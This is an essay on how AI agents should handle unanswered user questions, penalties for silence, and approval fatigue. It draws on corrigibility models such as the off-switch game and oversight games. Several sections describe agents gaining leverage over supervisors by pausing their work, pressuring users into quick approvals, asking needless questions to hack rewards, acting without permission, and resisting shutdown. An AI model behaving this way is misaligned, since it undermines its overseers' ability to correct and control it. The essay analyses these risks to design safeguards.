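An agent that pauses only the dependent work already makes silence a little inconvenient, because that work finishes late. A deliberate cost would go further, for example by stopping the user's other tasks as well. The argument for it has four premises:

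1. Users often choose not to answer.
2. A convenient fallback encourages that choice.
3. A less convenient fallback would get more users to answer.
4. The extra answers are worth more than the inconvenience.

If any of these is false, the cost achieves nothing or does more harm than good.

### Reasons for silence

The first premise is much weaker for agents than for cars. A driver has to be in the seat and able to respond while the automation is on. Users often leave an agent unattended, with the developer's encouragement, because being able to leave is much of the reason for using one. Someone who leaves an agent running overnight and sleeps through a question at 3 a.m. hasn't chosen to ignore it.

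Users may also still be working on their answer. In *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions*, a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, describes receiving up to ten questions at once, some of which needed investigation. Time ran out before the user could finish, and Cursor told the agent that the user had chosen to skip the questions.

In other cases, a request goes unanswered because of a software fault. Cursor confirmed a bug, reported in *`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*, in which a dropped connection produced the message "Questions skipped by the user", once after 44 seconds and once after three hours. Any inconvenience imposed in response would penalize users for something they didn't do.

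People who run several agents at once will also leave some requests waiting, however diligent they are, because they can only answer one at a time. Some users see a notification and decide to finish their film before answering. There seem to be no published figures on how many do this, so a developer can't assume that most requests left unanswered are being ignored deliberately.

### Whether convenient defaults encourage silence

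The second premise is plausible only where users know about the fallback. Someone who knows that Jules will approve its own plan has little reason to come back and approve it. But Anthropic introduced Claude Code's 60-second countdown without listing it in the changelog, so many users learned about it only when the agent went on without them.

Users also disagree about which fallback is convenient. Thariq, who made the change for the Claude Code team, explained on the discussion site Hacker News that questions had been blocking long-running jobs. One commenter sympathised because they had left a project that was meant to run for hours and returned to find that an early question had held it up. Others were alarmed that the agent had chosen for them. For those users, a wrong choice was worse than a delay, so the countdown gave them a reason to stay at the screen.

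A default therefore makes users less likely to answer mainly when they expect it to match what they want, and in those cases their answer would have added little. No published experiment appears to have compared how often people answer an agent that pauses and an agent that continues. A developer could easily run this experiment by giving each setting to a random half of its new users.

### Friction and the approve button

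Research on deliberate friction in AI tools offers some support for the third premise. The review *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) concludes that an extra click or a disclaimer can slow users down at critical points and reduce their reliance on the AI. Other researchers have delayed the AI's recommendation or asked people to decide for themselves before seeing it. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that most such studies concern choices between right and wrong answers, and fewer concern work that needs uninterrupted flow, such as writing.

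People also react to friction very differently. *Drag or Traction* (2026) studied designers who used AI output that the researchers had deliberately made harder to use as a finished product. Some described the friction as "liberating" and "like a game", while others found it only slowed them down.

These studies add friction for people who are already at the screen. An agent's pause has to influence someone who is away and may not find out about it until they return. Pauses might lead people to check their phones more often, but none of these studies tested that.

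Even when inconvenience brings people back, the quickest way to end it is to click "approve". Users can also avoid future requests. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission requests, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are text instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. Changing a setting that the developer provides is easier than fooling a camera, which a driver has to do to escape monitoring.

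*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Incident reports can't show how often automatic approval does no harm, but these suggest that putting more pressure on users to answer could make things worse.

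### What the extra answers are worth

The fourth premise is weakest for permission requests, because people review them badly. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once testers had seen at least 50 other prompts.

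Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with its own automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in a test environment where a mistake couldn't damage anything of theirs, and developers might be more careful with their own code.

Many working developers seem to approve some of their coding agents' actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 users of coding agents how often they did this for seven types of action. 64% often did it for at least one type, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed the code itself. The answers are self-reported and the sample isn't representative, but respondents had little reason to exaggerate their carelessness.

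Knowing about the dangers didn't make people more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both how many problems they heard about and how many requests they approved. A paused task might still influence people more than news of somebody else's accident, because the pause would affect them immediately.

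The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. The study warns that repeated approval may therefore reflect habit or fatigue rather than trust. Making unanswered requests inconvenient would add to the time pressure.

Leaving a permission request unanswered can be safer than answering it, because the agent doesn't act without approval. Suppose an agent makes 100 dangerous requests over several years and the user never answers 40 of them. If the user refuses 13.6% of the other 60, or about eight, 52 dangerous actions go ahead. If a penalty for not answering cuts the unanswered requests to ten, and the user still refuses 13.6% of the requests they answer, 78 go ahead. To avoid making things worse, the penalty would also have to raise that refusal rate to about 42%.

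The premise is stronger for clarifying questions, because the answer may contain something that only the user knows. Claude Code users seem to engage more with requests of this kind. According to Anthropic, they reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Part of the gap is probably because a plan contains more to disagree with and most individual commands are harmless, but users who reject 39% of plans are clearly not approving everything by reflex.

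### Eight tasks and a three-hour silence

Making an unanswered request deliberately inconvenient can delay far more work than the missing answer does. Suppose an agent is running eight tasks when it asks a question that affects two of them, and the user doesn't reply for three hours. Pausing only those two tasks causes a delay of 6 task-hours (a task-hour is one task delayed by one hour), while pausing all eight causes a delay of 24. The additional 18 task-hours are deliberate, since the other six tasks could have continued.

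If the agent makes 20 requests a month and the user leaves eight of them (40%) unanswered for three hours each, pausing only the dependent tasks loses 48 task-hours a month, and pausing every task loses 192. A full pause would lose 48 task-hours with just two unanswered requests, so it saves time over the partial pause only if the unanswered share falls below 10%. In general, the share has to fall to less than a quarter of its original level, because only a quarter of the tasks needed the answer.

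The full pause might instead bring the user back sooner. It would break even if 40% of requests still went unanswered but each silence lasted 45 minutes, or if the unanswered share fell to 20% and each silence lasted 90 minutes.

An agent that continues with a reversible default can lose even less time than one that pauses the dependent work. If the agent guesses wrong 30% of the time, and a wrong guess wastes the three hours spent on each of the two tasks, the average loss is 1.8 task-hours.

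| What the agent does | Task-hours lost per silence | Task-hours lost per month, with eight silences |
|---|---|---|
| Continues on a reversible default | 1.8 | 14.4 |
| Pauses the two dependent tasks | 6 | 48 |
| Pauses all eight tasks | 24 | 192 |

If undoing a wrong guess took no effort, guessing would lose no more time than pausing the two tasks, even if every guess were wrong. If 30% of guesses are wrong, pausing becomes better once cleaning up a wrong guess takes more than 14 task-hours. A payment or an email to a customer may be impossible to undo, so the agent shouldn't guess about those.

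The delay may also affect other people. One of the six unrelated tasks might be a refund that a customer is waiting for, or a report that a colleague needs by five o'clock. A car that has stopped safely can require the driver to restart it without inconveniencing anybody else much, but agents usually do work that somebody is waiting for. If the user is an employee who loses nothing when the refund is late, the full pause harms the customer while giving the employee little reason to answer requests. As in the readiness calculation, the penalty has to increase the supervisor's own loss.

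### When a deliberate cost is defensible

A deliberate cost makes most sense for someone who has agreed to be on duty. An engineer might supervise an agent that is updating a company's live servers between two and four in the morning. The engineer has promised to be available, the agent should rarely need to ask, and only the engineer may know whether customers can tolerate another ten minutes of downtime. In such a case, a developer or employer could reasonably add a cost if all of these conditions hold:

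- The user agreed to be available at that time, and the software can confirm that the request reached them.
- Requests are rare, and each needs something that the user knows or has to decide.
- The cost falls on the user and not on people waiting for the work.
- Careless approval isn't an easy way to avoid it.

The developer or employer should judge whether they hold, since an agent rewarded for finishing tasks might gain from hasty approvals.

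One inconvenience that could meet these conditions is a limit on new work. The agent would finish whatever it could, but the user couldn't start another task until they had answered the questions already waiting. The limit affects users when they are at the screen and able to answer, and it doesn't hold up a customer's refund. For permission requests, "leave it undone" should be as easy to click as "approve" and should count as an answer, or users will approve things just to clear the list.

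Watch mode met some of the same conditions. On a bank's website, it mostly protected the user's own money, and the user may have needed to watch for only a few minutes. Requiring users to watch the agent on every website would have made it useless to anyone who wanted to leave it working unattended.

### Asking fewer and better questions

Most agents don't meet these conditions, and their developers would gain more from improving the requests. A good start is for the agent to look for the answer itself. In Wang and colleagues' model, the answer is in the records with probability p, and if it is there, each search finds it with probability α. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

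q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the answer is there (p = 0.6), and a 50% chance that each search finds it if it is (α = 0.5). The first search then has a 30% chance of success. If the earlier searches fail, the second has a 21% chance, the third 14% and the fourth 8%. Each failure makes it more likely that the answer isn't there, so at some point the agent should ask. It can keep searching while it waits, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first.

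Agents can also ask earlier. Wang and colleagues find that this may work better when an agent has plenty of other work, because the person can answer while the agent does it. If each of the two dependent tasks in the example had three hours of other work left when the agent asked, a three-hour silence would not delay either task.

In simulations, Wang and colleagues' method for coordinating questions from several agents reduced total costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask. Their model assumes that the person always answers correctly and that the agents' actions don't affect how often the person is available. The results therefore support timing questions better, but they provide no evidence about penalties for unanswered requests.

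Requests should also make clear what people are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a routine-looking request to run a script called setup.py. Approving it allows any code in the script to run. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in the code, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review. The four included destructive commands and access to passwords and other secrets. Careful developers may be more likely both to inspect diffs and to review actions closely, but a list of the files a command would delete at least gives people something to check.

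Designers disagree about whether a request should recommend an answer. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026), a design for scientific agents, gives the user a set of choices, a recommendation and the facts behind it. The prompts in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) described the action without recommending approval. A recommendation seems useful for a question about time zones or discounts, where it saves the user thought. For a dangerous command, it would only make careless approval easier. *Research-Native by Construction* deals with this risk partly by never approving permission requests or high-risk confirmations automatically, however much autonomy the user has granted.

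Automated review can remove many routine requests. Anthropic's auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers, and in August 2026 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. Google added a second agent to Jules that criticises plans that will run without human approval. *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports 9.5% fewer failed tasks. Both results come from the companies that sell the products. Automated checks also miss things, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

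Developers seem to want agents to ask about much the same things. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% when their instructions were ambiguous. The engineer who built the chat prototype now runs three or four sessions in auto mode and checks on them when he needs to. When Claude Code reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, though, he switches back to manual approval and reads each comment himself.

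## Keeping the penalty out of the agent's control

The operator, meaning the company or person that deploys the agent, can decide in advance how large the penalty for an unanswered request is and when it applies. For example, an engineer on night duty might be unable to start new tasks until they have answered the questions already waiting. The operator could instead let the agent decide, by giving it a tool that pauses any of the engineer's other jobs, but that would give the agent leverage over the person who is supposed to oversee it.

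### How a penalty becomes leverage

Suppose an agent asks to install an unfamiliar software package, and the engineer expects the package to cause 20 minutes of repairs on average. If refusing carries no penalty, the engineer refuses. But if the agent can respond to a refusal by holding up the engineer's other work for 30 minutes, the engineer loses less time by approving. An agent that chooses the penalty can always set it slightly higher than the harm the engineer expects. The agent can't do this if the penalty is fixed at ten minutes for silence and zero for refusing.

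An agent can learn to do this without planning to. Developers often train agents by rewarding completed tasks. If an agent in training happens to pause the payroll run while it waits for permission, and the pause brings a quick approval, training makes the agent more likely to pause the run again. Someone reading the logs might see only a cautious agent that stops work when it is unsure.

### Corrigibility and the off-switch game

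Researchers call an AI system corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown from the people responsible for it. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to prevent shutdown, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues modelled when a robot would leave its off switch working. They note that an earlier approach, by Nate Soares and colleagues, at best left the robot indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

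In the game, the robot aims to serve the human's preferences but is uncertain what they are. It can act immediately, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets the action go ahead or switches the robot off. Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the action would save the human 60 minutes and a 40% chance that it would waste 60.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Average |
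|---|---|---|---|
| Act immediately | +60 | −60 | +12 |
| Propose it and wait | +60 | 0 | +36 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is better because the human stops only the bad actions. In general, the robot's gain from waiting is

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

where U is the action's value to the human, π(U) is the chance that the human lets it go ahead, and E means the average over what the robot considers possible. Here Δ is 36 − 12 = 24 minutes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the human is rational, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

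A robot that is certain what the human wants gains nothing by waiting, and loses if the human might make a mistake. Even an uncertain robot should wait only if the human's judgement is good enough, which in the example means choosing wrongly less than 40% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. They also warn against making a robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be too unsure of the human's preferences to be useful.

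Private information weakens the argument further. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) describes an assistant that has obtained code for deleting files. Only the assistant knows which version of the operating system the code works on, and only the human knows which version is installed. In some such cases, the two do best if the assistant acts without asking, even though the human is rational. An agent's uncertainty about preferences is therefore not enough to guarantee that it will defer.

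### When consulting the human has a cost

The original game assigns no cost to the human's attention. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) adds a cost for asking and a cost for overseeing, both set by the designer. At each step, the agent acts or asks while the human chooses to trust or oversee it. If the agent asks and the human doesn't oversee, the proposed action goes ahead.

Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, if an agent benefits from acting instead of asking, doing so can't make the human worse off. One condition, the "ask-burden" assumption, is that the human gains no separate benefit from being asked more often. The agent's and the human's incentives must also be compatible in a particular way, which the designer can ensure by giving both the same reward.

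The experiment used two language models, one playing the agent and the other the human, on tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. This shows that two programs can learn to coordinate when both are penalized for unnecessary questions, but not how people would respond, since a person may be away when the agent asks.

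Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, shows why the human must also take the request seriously. A warehouse robot detects that a shelf is about to collapse, which its operator can't see. The operator thinks the robot's next grasp has a 30% chance of being hazardous. A safe grasp is worth 430 to her and a hazardous one −840, so she expects a gain of 49 and would let the robot proceed. If she doesn't treat a request as a warning, the robot gains nothing by making one, and the shelf collapses.

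If the operator knows that the robot asks only about hazards, a request is a signal to stop it. Asking is then worthwhile if the loss from asking, 100, is less than 840 times the probability that she is an operator who would want to stop a hazardous grasp. That probability needs to be only about 12%. A penalty for silence would not solve the operator's original problem, because she could answer promptly and still say yes.

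### When silence has a cost

Neither model includes a penalty for silence. The following extension of the off-switch example is not taken from a published paper. Suppose that answering takes the human six minutes, that they answer with probability p, and that silence leaves the action undone but carries a penalty of K minutes. The average value of asking is then

p(36 − 6) − (1 − p)K

If the human answers half the time and there is no penalty, asking is worth 15 minutes, slightly more than the 12 minutes from acting immediately. Suppose a penalty of K minutes raises the answer rate to 80%. Asking is then worth 24 − 0.2K minutes, so the penalty benefits the human only if K is below 45.

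Once K exceeds 60, asking is worth less than acting immediately, so an agent that tries to spare the human the penalty would act without permission. A large penalty could therefore cause the unsupervised action that the request was meant to prevent, even if the agent's only goal is to serve the human's interests. For dangerous actions, the operator should require permission instead of letting the agent calculate whether to ask.

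### The pessimistic agent and its mentor

An agent can also defer out of pessimism. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that assigns probabilities to many models of the world. It takes the most probable models until they cover a chosen share of the total probability, such as 95%, and looks for the plan with the highest worst-case value across them. That value, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the agent's pessimistic value.

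Before each action, the agent may hand the choice to a mentor, either a person or a program known to be safe. The agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It defers if this estimate exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount. For example, if the pessimistic value is 0.5, the estimate is 0.8 and the random amount is spread evenly between 0 and 2, the chance of deferring is 15%. If the pessimistic value is zero, the agent always defers.

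Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while its chance of deferring to the mentor falls towards zero. If the designer makes the agent pessimistic enough, it will also probably never be the first to cause an event. This holds for a broad class of events, including disasters that nobody thought to describe. The proof uses a model in which all rewards drop to zero after the event. A sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps considering that model, so it either avoids the event or defers.

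The same result offers some protection against an agent that invents new forms of pressure. If nobody has ever paused the payroll run to get an answer, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't do it either, but the guarantee no longer applies once it has happened.

These results assume that the true world and the mentor's behaviour are among the agent's models, that the mentor is always available to choose an action when the agent asks, and that asking carries no penalty. If the mentor were away when every action had a worst-case value of zero, the agent would have no rule to follow. Pausing might not help, because its worst-case value could also be zero. The results about performance and deferring describe only what happens eventually, so an operator can't use them to work out how many nights the mentor must stay on call.

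Later work limits how much the agent relies on the mentor. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) counts the agent's queries, and *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) requires the agent to become self-sufficient even where mistakes are permanent. In both, the agent can still get help whenever it asks. No published model appears to guarantee safety when the mentor is sometimes unreachable.

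### Rewarding answered requests

A developer who wants an agent to consult its user might reward it for every request that gets an answer. Suppose a completed task earns one point and an answered request earns 0.1. If the agent asks 12 needless questions and the user answers 60% of them, it earns an average of 0.72 points. If a penalty for the user's silence raises the answer rate to 90%, the same questions earn 1.08 points, more than completing the task, so the penalty strengthens the agent's incentive to ask needless questions.

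Needless questions also make requests less informative. Suppose only one grasp in 20 in Tong's warehouse is hazardous and the robot always asks about those. If it also asks about more than about 10% of the safe ones, an operator who can't tell the requests apart does better to let every grasp go ahead, so forcing her to answer would only produce more approvals.

An agent can also exploit a reward for informative answers. *InfoPO* (2026) warns of "open-question reward hacking", in which an agent asks broad questions because long replies change its next action a lot, even if they contain nothing the task needs. The paper tests for this by comparing questions about a specific missing detail, such as an order number, with general ones such as "Could you tell me more?"

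One remedy, used in *Asking What Matters* (2026), is to score an agent's questions on four equally weighted measures, including whether the user can answer the question and whether the answer was already in the instructions. The paper also penalises generic questions, since rewarding answerability alone could teach an agent to ask things anyone can answer about any task. *LHAW* (2026), a test of agents on long tasks with missing information, flags repeated questions, unnecessary questions, and sets of three or more that improve the result too little.

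*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards a question by how much it raises the estimated probability of the correct final answer. A separate predictor, fixed during training, makes the estimate. If the agent being trained made it, the measure could drift as the agent changed. The penalty for silence needs the same separation, because an agent that influences how its requests are judged can improve its score without asking better questions.

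Penalising every question would create the opposite problem, an agent that never asks. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gives feedback on each request but includes a check against agents that avoid asking. Agents trained this way became better on new tasks at asking when they needed help and not asking otherwise.

### Rewarding quick answers

Rewarding an agent for getting fast answers encourages it to ask easy questions. Suppose it earns 1 − t/10 points for asking a question that takes t minutes to answer. A question about the colour of a button takes one minute and earns 0.9, while a question about whether a refund breaks company policy takes eight and earns 0.2. The agent would learn to ask about button colours, and to guess whether a refund breaks policy instead of asking.

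The agent might also learn to pressure the user. If it warns that other jobs are about to stop, and the user responds by guessing the refund policy after two minutes, the reward rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The agent could get a similar result by making "approve" the most prominent button or by asking just before a meeting. This is a prediction from the incentives, since no published experiment appears to have trained an agent to get quick answers and measured whether it pressures people.

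A better reward would equal a score for the quality of the finished work, minus a fixed penalty for each question, whether the user answered quickly, slowly or not at all. If a successful task earns one point and each question deducts 0.05, asking is worthwhile when it raises the chance of success by more than five percentage points. The developer still has to judge success carefully, because an agent can finish a task by getting careless approval for something harmful.

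### The operator sets the cost

The operator should set the penalty before the agent starts work, and the agent should be unable to change it. This prevents the agent from matching the penalty to the supervisor's reluctance.

But the agent may know much more than the operator about how urgent a question is, as Tong's robot does about the shelf, so a fixed penalty will be too small for some questions and too large for others. The operator can reduce the problem by setting different penalties for different kinds of action, as long as ordinary software, not the agent, decides which kind applies. Otherwise, the agent could label every question urgent. Some penalties will still be the wrong size, but that does less harm than letting the agent bargain with its supervisor.

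Operators, like carmakers, have their own interests. An employer might set a harsh penalty to get faster approvals, then blame the employee when one of those approvals turns out to be bad. Keeping the penalty out of the agent's control prevents the agent from gaining power over its supervisor, but it doesn't make the operator treat the supervisor fairly.

### The supervisor can see it and waive it

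Before accepting a shift, the supervisor should know how long they have to answer and the penalty for not answering. They should also be able to cancel the penalty if they were ill, the notification failed or the question was pointless.

Engineers who can cancel every penalty with one click may avoid penalties altogether. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (2026), a paper on AI tutors, cites a study in which half of 885 students switched off the guardrails when they had the option.

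The operator can record each waiver and review the record if waivers become frequent. A supervisor who wants help resisting temptation could also choose a setting that delays general waivers until the next day, while waivers for illness or a fault still work immediately. Removing waivers would cause its own problems. The same paper reports that students used unrestricted tools against course rules, and an engineer who can't waive an unfair penalty may likewise turn on automatic approval.

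### The agent gains nothing from it

The agent's reward should not rise when a supervisor incurs the penalty or answers to avoid it. It also should not fall when the supervisor incurs the penalty, because the agent might then try to spare the supervisor by acting without asking.

Keeping the penalty entirely out of the agent's control is hard, because answers help the agent finish its work. If each question subtracts 0.05 from the agent's reward and 50% of questions are answered, asking benefits the agent only if an answer would raise its chance of success by more than ten percentage points. If the fallback penalty raises the answer rate to 80%, that threshold falls to about six points. The agent therefore asks more, even though the penalty is not part of its reward.

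The operator can contain this indirect benefit by capping the number of requests per shift that can carry a penalty and applying the penalty only during agreed hours. These limits also stop an agent that is indifferent to the penalty from imposing it carelessly, for instance by asking at 3 a.m. During testing, reviewers should compare the agent's behaviour with and without the penalty. If it asks more trivial questions when silence is penalised, the indirect benefit is still influencing it.

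### Stop orders carry no penalty

Supervisors can face a penalty for not responding, but they should not face one for refusing a request or ordering the agent to stop. In the off-switch game, the robot benefits from waiting because the human stops it whenever the action is bad. If pressing the switch took 30 minutes of the human's time, a rational person would let through an action they expected to waste 20 minutes. The penalty would allow harmful actions and make the human's decision a less reliable guide to what they want. Switching off a car's steering assistance whenever the driver corrects it is a similar mistake, because it penalizes the driver for intervening.

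The stop order also has to work when the agent hasn't asked anything. In both Overman and Bayati's model and Tong's, the human can't override an agent that acts without asking, so neither covers this case.

A supervisor could stop the agent just to avoid a penalty for silence. They would lose the rest of its work for the night, which already discourages this, and the operator can deal with repeated misuse after the shift. Tolerating some evasion is safer than making anyone hesitate to stop an agent.

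A harder problem is that stopping the agent can do damage even if nobody imposes a penalty. If the engineer stops an agent halfway through moving a customer database, the database may be unusable. The agent could therefore gain leverage by starting the move before asking its question. To prevent this, the operator can require the agent to ask before it begins any step that is hard to interrupt, and to save a working copy that the engineer can restore.
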